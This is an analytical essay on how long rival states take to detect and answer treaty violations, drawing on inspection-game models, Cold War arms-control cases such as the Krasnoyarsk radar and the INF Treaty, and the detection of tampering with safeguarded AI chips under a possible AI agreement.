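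Deterrence between peer rivals is still possible, because Avenhaus measures every payoff relative to the value of complying, so *b* need not be a penalty in the usual sense. A state loses *c* − *p* when it loses the benefit of mutual restraint, and it gains *t* − *c* by cheating unnoticed. Substituting these into his formula gives a required probability of detection of (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*), the same fraction as in the repeated game and, in other letters, in the earlier comparison of Schelling and Iklé.

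To a would-be cheater, a delayed response is therefore equivalent to an uncertain one. When *d* = 0.9, a certain response after six quarters deters about as well as an immediate response that has a 53% chance of coming. If B has a probability *q* of ever catching A, and responds after *k* quarters when it does, the condition becomes *qdᵏ* ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*). If *t* = 5 and inspectors catch 80% of violations rather than all of them, the longest delay that still deters A falls from six quarters to four.

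An informal report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, arrives at the same fraction by another route. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, wrote it while Washington was asking the Soviet Union to accept short-notice inspections of any site where it suspected cheating. They rank four outcomes for the inspected state. The best is undetected cheating, which they set at 1, and the worst is a false accusation, set at 0. In between are accepted compliance (*V*₃) and, lower down, cheating that the inspector challenges (*V*₂). If *x* is the chance that the inspector responds to real cheating and *y* the chance that he leaves an innocent state alone, compliance pays when

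*x*(1 − *V*₂) + *yV*₃ > 1.

If the inspector never accuses an innocent state, the condition reduces to *x* > (1 − *V*₃)/(1 − *V*₂), the same fraction as before. Suppose that *V*₃ is 0.6 and *V*₂ is 0.2. The inspector then has to respond to more than half of all real violations. If he wrongly accuses an innocent state a fifth of the time, he has to respond to more than 65%, because false accusations make good behaviour less rewarding.

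Lippitz and Strait show that inspections can raise *x*, because inspectors may find a forbidden item where satellites had picked up only something suspicious. But inspections can also lower *x* if a government decides to act only after inspectors confirm what its satellites detected. The cheater can then refuse entry, move the item or hide it, leaving the government without the confirmation it requires. An AI agreement in which B could respond only after examining the chips in person would have this flaw, and the visit would also lengthen the response delay.

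They also identified a way for inspections to deter cheating without detecting it. To hide from inspectors as well as satellites, a cheater might have to scatter its factories and spend so much more on each illegal missile that the missiles would hardly be worth having. This mattered to them because they thought the Soviet Union would use any means available to stop an inspection from exposing a violation.

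Their framework includes the chance of a response but not its timing. Avenhaus adds timing in a second model, where the violator's gain grows in proportion to the time before detection. The model has one lighter check during the year and a thorough inspection at the end that is sure to find any violation. Without the interim check, the sanction has to exceed the gain from a full year of cheating. Leaving false alarms aside, a perfect interim check lowers that threshold to half a year's gain, and one that misses half of all violations lowers it to two-thirds of a year's gain. When the inspected state can't observe the interim check, and so can't wait for it to pass before starting to cheat, Avenhaus's formula gives about 37% of a year's gain.

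Peer rivals can therefore make up for small sanctions by checking more often. Adding three perfect checks, spread evenly through the year, to the one at the end would limit undetected cheating to at most three months. Losing the agreement would then need to hurt A only a quarter as much as a full year of cheating would help it.

In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger call games of this sort "playing for time" and distinguish them from "critical time" games, in which the inspector either finds the violation in time or doesn't. Their distinction closely matches the one between the repeated game and the game with a decisive lead. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) had introduced critical time into the study of deterrence, defining it as the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its objectives. B would have to set this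 interval shorter than *m*, because it needs time to act after its inspectors report.

### When one side reacts more slowly

The delay condition has to hold for A and B separately, because each side's incentive to cheat depends on how slowly the other responds. If A can respond within two quarters but B needs eight, then with *t* = 5 and *d* = 0.9, A has reason to cheat and B doesn't. Speeding up A's response would not save the agreement.

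Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a study for RAND, examined a case of unequal delay without equations. He thought Schelling had set the style for much of the writing on deterrence, and he objected that this writing assumed symmetrical opponents and had no explicit time dimension. In his model, the United States is ahead in strategic weapons, but the Soviet Union has more freedom to shift its budget and knows more about American forces than the United States knows about Soviet ones. American reactions therefore lag behind Soviet actions.

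Averch compares a Soviet Union that sincerely wants stable deterrence with one that secretly seeks superiority. He finds that both would behave in much the same way for years, even under adequate inspection. Either would need to replace its vulnerable missiles and do a lot of research. Either might willingly destroy old weapons in front of inspectors, since it was going to replace them anyway, and might even dismantle a factory for new missiles if its plans relied on the generation after those. In his model, the state seeking superiority has good reason to sign an agreement about weapons it no longer needs, because the agreement makes the other side less wary.

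Timing matters most in Averch's example of civil defence, which a state would need before it could risk a first strike. If shelters take much longer to build than missiles, a ban on shelters gives useful warning, because the state has to break it early. If the state can build shelters quickly, it can obey the ban until its missiles are ready and then renounce it. Inspectors would report full compliance until almost the last moment. Averch suggested that the United States keep standby capacity to produce weapons as a hedge, though he noted that bringing this capacity into use could take a long time.

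He didn't claim that arms control was bad for the United States on balance, and some of his assumptions no longer hold, such as that the Soviet budget was limited only by what a population living at subsistence would tolerate. But B could face the same problem with an AI agreement. If A has discovered how to get better models without large training runs, it can accept a strict cap on those runs and admit inspectors everywhere. A's chips would pass every inspection, and B would learn of the advance too late.

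Even a real violation may begin late and move fast. *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options* (Edmunds and Strait, 1989), a companion to the suspect-site report, considers a state that stockpiles components so that it can assemble complete weapons quickly once it abandons the treaty. The paper also assumes that a cheater chooses the route where it is least likely to be caught. In one illustration, a weapon needs components, assembly and deployment, with two covert methods for each of the first two stages. The four routes have chances of escaping detection between 43% and 57%, and the cheater takes the 57% route. Better monitoring of a component factory on one of the other routes wouldn't reduce that chance. For B, the value of *q* in the delay condition is therefore the chance of catching A on A's best route, which might not involve tampering with governed chips.

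### An AI pause with a shrinking window

Among recent work, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the situation of A and B. It models a pause in which a leading country and a follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either country may secretly resume development. The leader's response window is the time the follower would need to catch up, minus the time the leader would need to restart its own programme. Findings of cheating arrive at random times, and more often if the countries spend more on monitoring.

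The follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. About four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that breaks out, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. Deterrence then requires the chance of detecting a breakout within the window to be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. With a twelve-month window, a monitoring system that would take 31 months on average to find a violation meets this requirement.

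That is poor protection, because a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula, even the most monitoring that either country would pay for in the example leaves the follower a chance of about 51%. The same inspectors can therefore be adequate for discouraging a calculating rival but badly inadequate for warning B about one that has already decided to cheat.

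The window also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Deterrence therefore takes more and more monitoring, which after month 18.9 costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If the leader needs a month to restart, this point comes at month 14.8, and if it needs two, at month 10.9. In this example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

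Equally matched rivals do worse, because any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan therefore has to specify how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement works at the baseline cost of monitoring. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is twelve months, and until month 22.8 if it is eighteen. Cheaper monitoring would help, and Gan thinks its cost can decide whether near equals can start an agreement at all.

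Gan's results depend heavily on his assumption about what counts as decisive. In the main example, being overtaken counts as losing. Yet in the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day and passes the paused leader still reaches the end point second, because its research is slow and the leader restarts on schedule after three years. As Gan acknowledges, the follower's breakout is decisive only if it can make some use of a temporary lead.

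B must also want to respond. In Gan's game, a country restarts only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk of catastrophe. His illustrative payoffs meet this condition. But he bases his model on a scenario in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3%. When he uses those risks instead, the leader prefers to keep waiting rather than restart for roughly the first six months, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower during that time. Roberts's example of biological weapons has the same structure.

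*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a simpler model, in which two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before pausing serves each state's own interest, and the gap between the two states is a central variable. The frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The paper also discusses a hazard of transparency: a state that knows too much about its rival's progress may spend less on safety. A warning could have that effect on B.

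### Assumed payoffs and single-minded states

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide two of the values he uses to build his payoffs: what a country gains from surviving and what it gains from control. The results are sensitive to such choices. If the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and the last month of cooperation moves from 18.9 to 2.9. Gan counts only money and effort as monitoring costs, whereas Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control centres on the secrets that inspections reveal. The models are more useful for showing which quantities matter, and in which direction, than for predicting when a treaty will end.

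The models also treat each state as one person with one set of preferences. Lippitz and Strait admitted that real verification involves "multi-faceted governments" whose values keep changing, and they doubted that anyone could draw the boundary of compliance precisely. In A, the head of a laboratory might gain from a breakout that leaves the country worse off. In B, the ministry that receives the inspectors' report may not be the one that controls the chips. In the algebra, *k* is a fixed number that both sides know. For a real government, it depends on how long the ministries take to agree, and A would have to guess that time before deciding whether to cheat.

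## What rivals did after detecting superpower violations

In the models above, both sides know exactly how long the response delay is. American negotiators never had such a figure, but they included time in their test of a good treaty.

### A standard with a deadline

During the first US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic missiles, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. According to the Congressional Research Service, its officials believed that the Soviet Union would violate provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would suffer politically if it did not respond. Their new standard, "effective verification", therefore also covered smaller violations that might need only a political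 response.

Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known definition of effective verification. He said the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). James Baker, a later secretary of state, added that the United States should also be able to spot "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Christopher Ford, who had worked on verification in George W. Bush's State Department, considers the two requirements together the closest thing to an official test.

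In practice the old and new standards were hard to tell apart. When Nitze defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised warning, which falls well short of proof. He claimed high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force without Washington getting "some indication" of it.

The definition leaves open what counts as militarily significant. Ford's example is China, which he said in 2009 had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons. Material for 30 more wouldn't have upset the balance, whereas in a world without nuclear weapons the first hidden bomb would matter at once. Schelling made the same point about small arsenals. Governments can also change the threshold to suit their politics. In 2005 Paula DeSutter, then the State Department's head of verification, conceded that a 2002 treaty with Russia on strategic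 warheads was not effectively verifiable, but she thought this mattered little because relations were friendly, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Bush Administration and Verification*.

The Congressional Research Service warns that calling a treaty verifiable does not mean the United States could or would act on a violation. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected it not to act, because they thought it lacked either the military means or the will.

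Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that arms control treaties between the two countries have no enforcement mechanism, so the two governments normally design them to survive a significant violation and still leave enough time for an adequate response.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them, puts numbers on the same idea. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, and sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under its "timeliness goals", inspectors should detect a diversion of that size within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel,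 and a year for low-enriched uranium.

These goals roughly follow the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. For spent fuel the estimate is one to three months, so detection on schedule might come just as the components were ready. For plutonium metal it is seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still report the loss after the state had finished the components. The goals also include no time for a response. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists detection, timeliness and response as separate factors in whether an agreement is viable, and leaves response to governments and the Security Council.

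### The end of the test moratorium

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons after 30 October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after 3 November. Schelling took this halt as his model of conditional restraint. Neither side had signed anything, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. France, an American ally, then tested four bombs in the Sahara. "Violation" is therefore a strong word for the Soviet Union's later resumption of testing, but it is still the clearest case on record of a superpower dropping a restraint and its rival following.

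On 28 August 1961 Soviet broadcasts warned aircraft away from part of Siberia. Two days later Moscow announced that it would test, and on 1 September it did. Acoustic stations abroad detected the explosion the same day. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), an official history by a physicist who helped run the American tests, counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton. The largest, still the most powerful bomb ever exploded, yielded 63 megatons according to Ogle and about 50 according to most later accounts.

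A programme of that size takes long preparation. According to a meeting record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official later estimated that Soviet logistics had probably begun in the spring of 1961 and that the heavy build-up in the north had started no earlier than July. Weapons design had continued vigorously since 1958. If the breakout began with those logistics, the Soviet Union had a head start of roughly five months before the first explosion revealed it.

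The Soviet Union had meanwhile hinted that it might resume testing. Its negotiator in Geneva said in the spring that French testing might compel it to. At the end of July, Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that he had so far resisted. But a panel of scientists advising Kennedy could find no evidence either that the Soviet Union was testing in secret or that it was not.

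Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume on 5 September, saying that the United States had "no other choice" (Kennedy (1961), *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). The first took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. By then the White House had announced ten Soviet tests.

It took only two weeks because much of the work had already been done. The White House had asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby test plan on 8 August, according to a list of documents in the State Department's *August 1961* records. Kennedy had decided that month to prepare for underground tests without committing himself to conducting them. Since late 1959, officials in Nevada had been working to be ready to test within 90 days.

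The Nevada explosion was a weak response in kind because it was small and underground, while the Soviet Union was exploding very large weapons in the open air. In August, Kennedy had asked his scientific panel what would happen if the two countries tested in this way. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, also thought it would be hard to test effectively and quickly enough underground.

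The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion and more than five months after the Soviet series had ended. This was partly because Kennedy was reluctant to spread fallout and still hoped for a treaty. But the United States had also dismantled most of its testing infrastructure. The military task force that ran the Pacific tests had shrunk during the moratorium and was gone by 1961, so the government had to assemble a new one and arrange to use Christmas Island, then a British possession. The foreword to Ogle's history calls the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

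The trouble continued after testing resumed. In June 1962 a Thor rocket carrying a warhead for a high-altitude test broke up about a minute after launch, and debris fell on Johnston Island, the Pacific launch site. A second attempt in July succeeded. Later that month, another Thor caught fire on the pad. The safety officer blew it up to prevent a larger explosion, but this contaminated the pad with plutonium and put it out of use for weeks. Kennedy, who had been urging his officials to hurry, wanted to know why they had picked that missile. Before the United States could launch again, the Soviet Union had begun another test series.

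None of this seems to have endangered the United States, mainly because it takes a long time to turn a successful test into a weapon in service. On 7 September 1961, American intelligence judged it very unlikely that tests of new designs could add to Soviet military capabilities within the next few months (State Department, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, 1961). A week earlier, Kennedy had declared the existing American stockpile "wholly adequate" (*White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*, 1961). He had political reasons to sound calm, but his scientific panel had reached a similar view in July, before the Soviet Union resumed testing, when it found no particular weapons test so urgent that a delay in deciding would be critical.

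The panel didn't think this would hold indefinitely, and it warned against extending the moratorium for another period as long as the first. Kennedy made the same argument in March 1962, telling the country that a nation refraining from tests couldn't match the gains of one conducting them. The eight months were tolerable partly because the period was short.

### Staying ready to test

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American military leaders and senators supported the treaty on condition that the country stay prepared to leave it. One of the resulting safeguards, Safeguard C, required the government to stay able to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

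Preparing in advance to resume nuclear testing was an attempt to shorten the delay in responding to a violation. The N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Tests*, a report from September 1964, describes plans for a rehearsal near Johnston Island the following month, with aircraft and unloaded weapons but no nuclear explosives. The agencies involved had been considering how to resume testing within two or three months. By 1968 they had a list of tests to carry out between the second and twenty-fourth months after an order to resume.

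The following year the government cut the programme's budget and accepted a longer response time. It handed control of Johnston Island to the Air Force but kept the right to return, and it let other agencies borrow the facilities in Hawaii. By then the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty for six years, apart from some fallout that drifted across borders, and the money must have looked wasted. In 1985 John Foster, who wrote the foreword to Ogle's history, warned that underground testing maintained only a small fraction of what the country would need to test in the atmosphere again. Foster was not neutral, since he had favoured resuming tests even before the Soviet Union did, but his complaint fits the record, because readiness was easiest to fund while people remembered being caught unprepared.

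### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited both superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) explain in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* why the negotiators paid particular attention to large radars. A state could build interceptors and launchers secretly, store them, and deploy them fairly fast, but a radar able to direct them took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and was far too big to hide from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

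The negotiators restricted the part of the forbidden system that took longest to build, so any country that wanted a nationwide defence would have to start by building an enormous structure in a prohibited location.

The Soviet leadership reportedly decided in 1979 to build a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Work began in 1981 or 1982. American intelligence found the site in July 1983, a year or more after construction started, although one of its buildings would eventually be 270 feet tall. Analysts apparently had no reason to look there. At the usual Soviet pace, though, the radar was still some three to six years from completion, and a nationwide defence would also have needed interceptors.

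Former Soviet officials say they chose the site for convenience. A legal site in the far north would have meant building on permafrost, a long way from roads and railways. They expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and to treat it as a technicality. The case clearly illustrates Iklé's objection, since the builders assumed they would be detected and went ahead because they expected no serious consequences.

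Washington raised the matter that autumn in the commission the two countries had set up for such complaints, and made it public in January 1984. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, though the design was odd for that purpose because the radar faced the horizon and couldn't see overhead. In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit. They concluded that the radar was badly suited both to tracking satellites and to directing interceptors, but agreed that its position conflicted with the treaty.

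Moscow had meanwhile been looking for a bargain. From October 1985 it offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain, which it said also broke the treaty. Podvig and Woolf think that complaint had some technical merit. Later Moscow offered to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to withdraw from the treaty, and in 1988 it offered to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. Washington insisted on demolition down to the foundations. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally, and a month later his foreign minister called it a clear violation of the treaty. The two sides last negotiated over the radar in 1992, when they discussed whether Russia could turn it into a furniture factory.

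For six years, the United States knew about the violation but neither built a forbidden radar of its own nor left the treaty. In 1986 President Reagan announced responses to Soviet violations in general, including faster work on a new cruise missile and an end to his policy of observing an unratified 1979 treaty on strategic arms. Koch and colleagues find that none of these responses was tailored to Krasnoyarsk. The administration had also declared compliance with old agreements an essential condition for new ones. It repeated this in March 1987 but signed the INF Treaty nine months later.

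The lack of a military response did no visible harm. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value and say the United States didn't need to do anything in particular to stop the Soviet Union from benefiting from it. But some Pentagon officials at the time thought the site was ideal for directing a nationwide defence. Neither view was tested, because the radar never entered service.

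Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to American persistence and secondly to Gorbachev's rise to power. Podvig and Woolf give more weight to Gorbachev's desire for a strategic arms treaty, which the US Senate might have rejected with the radar still standing. Persistence alone had achieved nothing with his predecessors, and Gorbachev defended the radar for four years before giving it up, so American persistence and Gorbachev's aims probably both mattered. Roberts found a similar pattern among weaker violators, which rarely returned to compliance without a change of regime.

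### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed all of theirs by 1991, and inspectors stayed until May 2001. After that, each side had only satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other.

Russia began flight-testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008, according to later American statements. The INF Treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The United States concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, then to shorter ranges from a mobile one, and had combined the results to develop a weapon the treaty banned. Each test could look innocent by itself, but together they were a violation because both launchers had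 fired the same missile.

This helps explain why the warning took so long to produce results. American officials were worried by about 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and complained that it had seen no evidence. The treaty's commission didn't hold a formal meeting on the subject until late 2016. Washington named the missile only in late 2017 and waited another year to explain in public what Russia had done with it.

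Podvig and Woolf consider the American evidence convincing "by all indications". The United States showed it to some allies, who agreed with its conclusion, but never released it to Russia or the public. Such secrecy usually protects the satellites or people that supplied the information, but here it also kept the two governments from ever agreeing on the facts, which they had more or less done over Krasnoyarsk. The Obama administration apparently wanted Moscow to admit the violation before it would discuss remedies, and Moscow wasn't going to do so.

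The United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018 and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. It could do so this quickly because it had announced in 2017 that it would begin research on such a missile, which the treaty permitted short of flight tests. The test used a version of the naval launcher that Russia had long said could fire prohibited missiles from land, and Russia pointed this out.

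Deployment came later than testing. The US Army received its first battery of launchers for missiles in this range in late 2022 and first sent one abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. That July, the United States and Germany announced that similar weapons would be temporarily deployed in Germany starting in 2026. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by the limits it had declared for itself after the treaty ended.

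The United States held its test about eleven years after the first Russian tests, and stationed a matching launcher overseas about sixteen years after them. This was late as a response to Russia, and the launcher went to Asia with China in mind. China had never been a party to the treaty and had built up a large force of such missiles.

The United States could respond slowly because the treaty covered only ground-launched missiles. American ships, submarines and bombers already carried cruise missiles that could reach many of the same targets. The Russian missile gave commanders in Europe new problems, especially because mobile launchers are hard to find, but NATO still had ways to respond.

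### A weapon the rival didn't want back

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could only consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, but at about the time it ratified the treaty, it was expanding its germ-weapons work behind a network of apparently civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The network eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work would have looked normal in overhead images, because vaccine plants use many of the same fermenters as anthrax plants.

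In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States asked Moscow about it in March 1980, and Moscow replied that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Some respected American scientists found this plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. In the early 1990s an American-led team was finally able to work in the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

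Washington had been right in 1980, but it couldn't prove its case and didn't know how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, revealed the programme's scale after defecting to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors confronted Gorbachev's government in May 1990, and some site visits followed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. The visits stopped within a few years, and American governments have continued to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

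Even perfect evidence in 1980 probably wouldn't have produced a response in kind because, as Roberts said, the United States didn't want germ weapons back. It spent more on defensive research during the 1980s and relied on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but neither step took away what the Soviet Union had learned. Earlier proof would still have helped the United States match vaccines and detectors to the actual threat and apply diplomatic pressure sooner. But that pressure might have fallen on Leonid Brezhnev, who had less reason to give in than Gorbachev or Yeltsin did.

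Inspections might not have solved the problem either. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement to add them to the convention, arguing that inspections would burden legitimate laboratories without deterring cheats. DeSutter called the draft "a feel-good agreement".

### Where the time went

The table gives the delays, using the first explosion, construction work or flight test as the start of each violation, except for the biological programme, where it uses the date the treaty took effect.

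| Case | Start | Evidence reaches the rival | Response in kind | Response delay | Was the gain offset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | 1 September 1961 | Same day | Underground test, 15 September 1961; atmospheric test, 25 April 1962 | 2 weeks; nearly 8 months | Apparently, with help from a large stockpile |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981–82 | July 1983 | None | None made | Little to offset; the radar never operated |
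| 9M729 missile | About 2008 | About 2011 | Missile test, August 2019; overseas deployment, April 2024 | About 11 years; about 16 years | Partly, mostly by weapons already in service |
| Biological weapons | 1975 | Suspicion by 1980; an insider's account in 1989 | None | None made | No; partial protection from defensive research and nuclear deterrence |

In the two later cases that involved missiles or radars, detection took up a small part of the time between violation and response. With the 9M729, about three years passed before American officials were seriously concerned, and about eight more before the United States tested a missile in reply. Better satellites might have shortened the first period, but diplomacy, secrecy and doubts about whether to leave the treaty took up the other eight years. The biological programme is the exception, because lack of proof was the obstacle for most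 of a decade.

These delays were tolerable because the weapons took a long time to build and deploy. The Soviet Union needed years to finish a radar, and neither power could turn a test explosion into a deployed warhead within a few months. The ABM Treaty's negotiators chose what to restrict partly because it took a long time to build. An agreement on governed chips could similarly control the construction of large data centres, but once the chips are installed, a violation could happen much faster.

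Existing arsenals mattered at least as much. Each time, the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, which the violation didn't take away. It could wait to see how serious a Soviet test or a Russian missile was, because it could still have retaliated after misjudging the threat for a year. An AI developer doesn't automatically have that protection. Last year's model may still be useful, but whether it would protect its owner from a rival's current model depends on how far apart their capabilities are.

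The events of 1961 also come close to a natural experiment in the value of preparation. Kennedy could respond to the Soviet tests with his own in Nevada or the Pacific. Nevada had a readiness plan and tested within two weeks, while the Pacific operation had lost its organisation and took nearly eight months. Kennedy was also more reluctant to test in the atmosphere, which accounts for some of the delay in the Pacific. Still, the rush to rebuild the operation there and the string of failed launches suggest that he couldn't have gone much faster by deciding sooner. Preparation also helped with the missile test of August 2019. Two years of permitted research let the United States fly a missile sixteen days after it was free to, though it needed years more to deploy any.

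### Violations outside the four cases

These four cases were chosen because someone found a violation, so they can't show how often violations go undetected, and the table has no detection delays for those that do. The Soviet biological programme almost went undetected. If the Sverdlovsk laboratory had not had its accident and Pasechnik had not defected, it might appear today that both superpowers had kept the treaty.

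These cases are just as uninformative about deterrence. A government that considered cheating and decided against it would usually have no reason to say so. Koch and colleagues, who studied Krasnoyarsk alongside three violations by weaker states, conclude that deterring a determined violator is perhaps nearly impossible. They admit that their sample could be called skewed because it includes only cases of noncompliance, but reply that agreements nobody ever broke are rare. Yet a treaty that was broken once may still have prevented many other violations. The 9M729 appeared only after the INF inspectors had left. Inspections may have deterred Russia until then, or Russia in the 1990s may have had neither the money nor the wish for such a missile.

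Some violations that Washington detected never became disputes. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, essentially an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads on it. The 1991 strategic arms treaty didn't allow this, and Podvig and Woolf think the breach could be called militarily significant because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise couldn't have. The United States apparently decided not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would treat the RS-24 as a new type of missile and mark its container with a red box so that inspectors could tell it from the old one. After 1963, underground tests by both superpowers also sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, possibly breaching the test ban. The National Security Archive (2013) describes how an informal understanding spared both of them public criticism.

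The United States is also the accuser in all four cases. Moscow had complaints too, such as those about the radars in Greenland and Britain or the naval launchers on land, and a history written from its archives might show different delays. An open society is easier to watch, and a government that controls its press and parliament may be able to respond faster once it has decided what to do.

The slowness is hard to interpret. Washington spent six years arguing about a radar and about as long arguing with Moscow over a missile, perhaps because delay seemed to carry little risk. In September 1961, when the stakes looked higher, Kennedy acted within days. A government that believed a rival was a few months from a decisive lead might act at least that fast. No superpower has yet had to respond to a treaty violation under that kind of deadline, so we can't tell from the record whether urgency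 would shorten the argument or make the first mistake more harmful.

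## How quickly tampering with AI chips could be detected

No two great powers have ever run a system of safeguards on AI chips, so there are no measurements of how long it takes to detect tampering. An estimate has to add up the time taken by each step between the tampering and a finding that state A was responsible, and several of those times can only be guessed. A tampered chip sits in a closed building, where state B can learn about it only from inspectors, spies or the safeguards themselves. American intelligence took a year or more to notice even the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was too big to hide.

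### From a broken seal to a finding

B's first evidence of tampering could be a damaged seal, a message from a sensor in a server cabinet, a failed or missing attestation, or a chip count that comes up short. A sensor can transmit within seconds, but a broken seal goes unnoticed until somebody looks at it. If each chip sends an attestation once a day, a server can reject a bad signature on the day it arrives. A missing attestation is harder to interpret, because operators switch chips off for repairs and networks fail, so the monitors would probably wait for several missed reports before raising an alarm. A short count shows only that a chip disappeared sometime since the last count.

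Somebody then has to ask the data centre's operator what happened, and the operator will want time to investigate. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offers a version of the US Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, that would let the Commerce Department require reports about chips whose location a safeguard can't confirm, including cases with evidence of tampering. The department would have to take into account "reasonable time" for verifying or repairing the safeguard. That is fair to a company with a faulty server, but in a treaty between rivals it would give A a lawful way to delay the alarm, and B's negotiators would want to limit the time allowed to a few days.

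If the operator's answer isn't good enough, inspectors go to the site. They can compare the chip's casing and seal with photographs taken at installation, which might take an afternoon. A laboratory examination might take weeks, if A lets the chip leave the building. Harack and colleagues also consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and say that any technique able to do so would probably destroy the chip.

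B still has to decide who was responsible. If forty chips are missing, an employee may have stolen them. Seals damaged with the same marks in three cities suggest something more organised, as does a sudden refusal to admit inspectors, but neither proves that A's government gave an order. A treaty could shorten this step by making each government answerable for every chip it has declared, whoever opened it. B would then need to show only that A had lost or given up control of the chips.

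The closest real cases involve smuggling. *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (Exame, 2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, using replica servers to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors brought charges the following March, about ten months later. Detection may have taken less time than that, since investigators may have known about the shipments long before they charged anyone. B would also need less proof than a criminal case requires.

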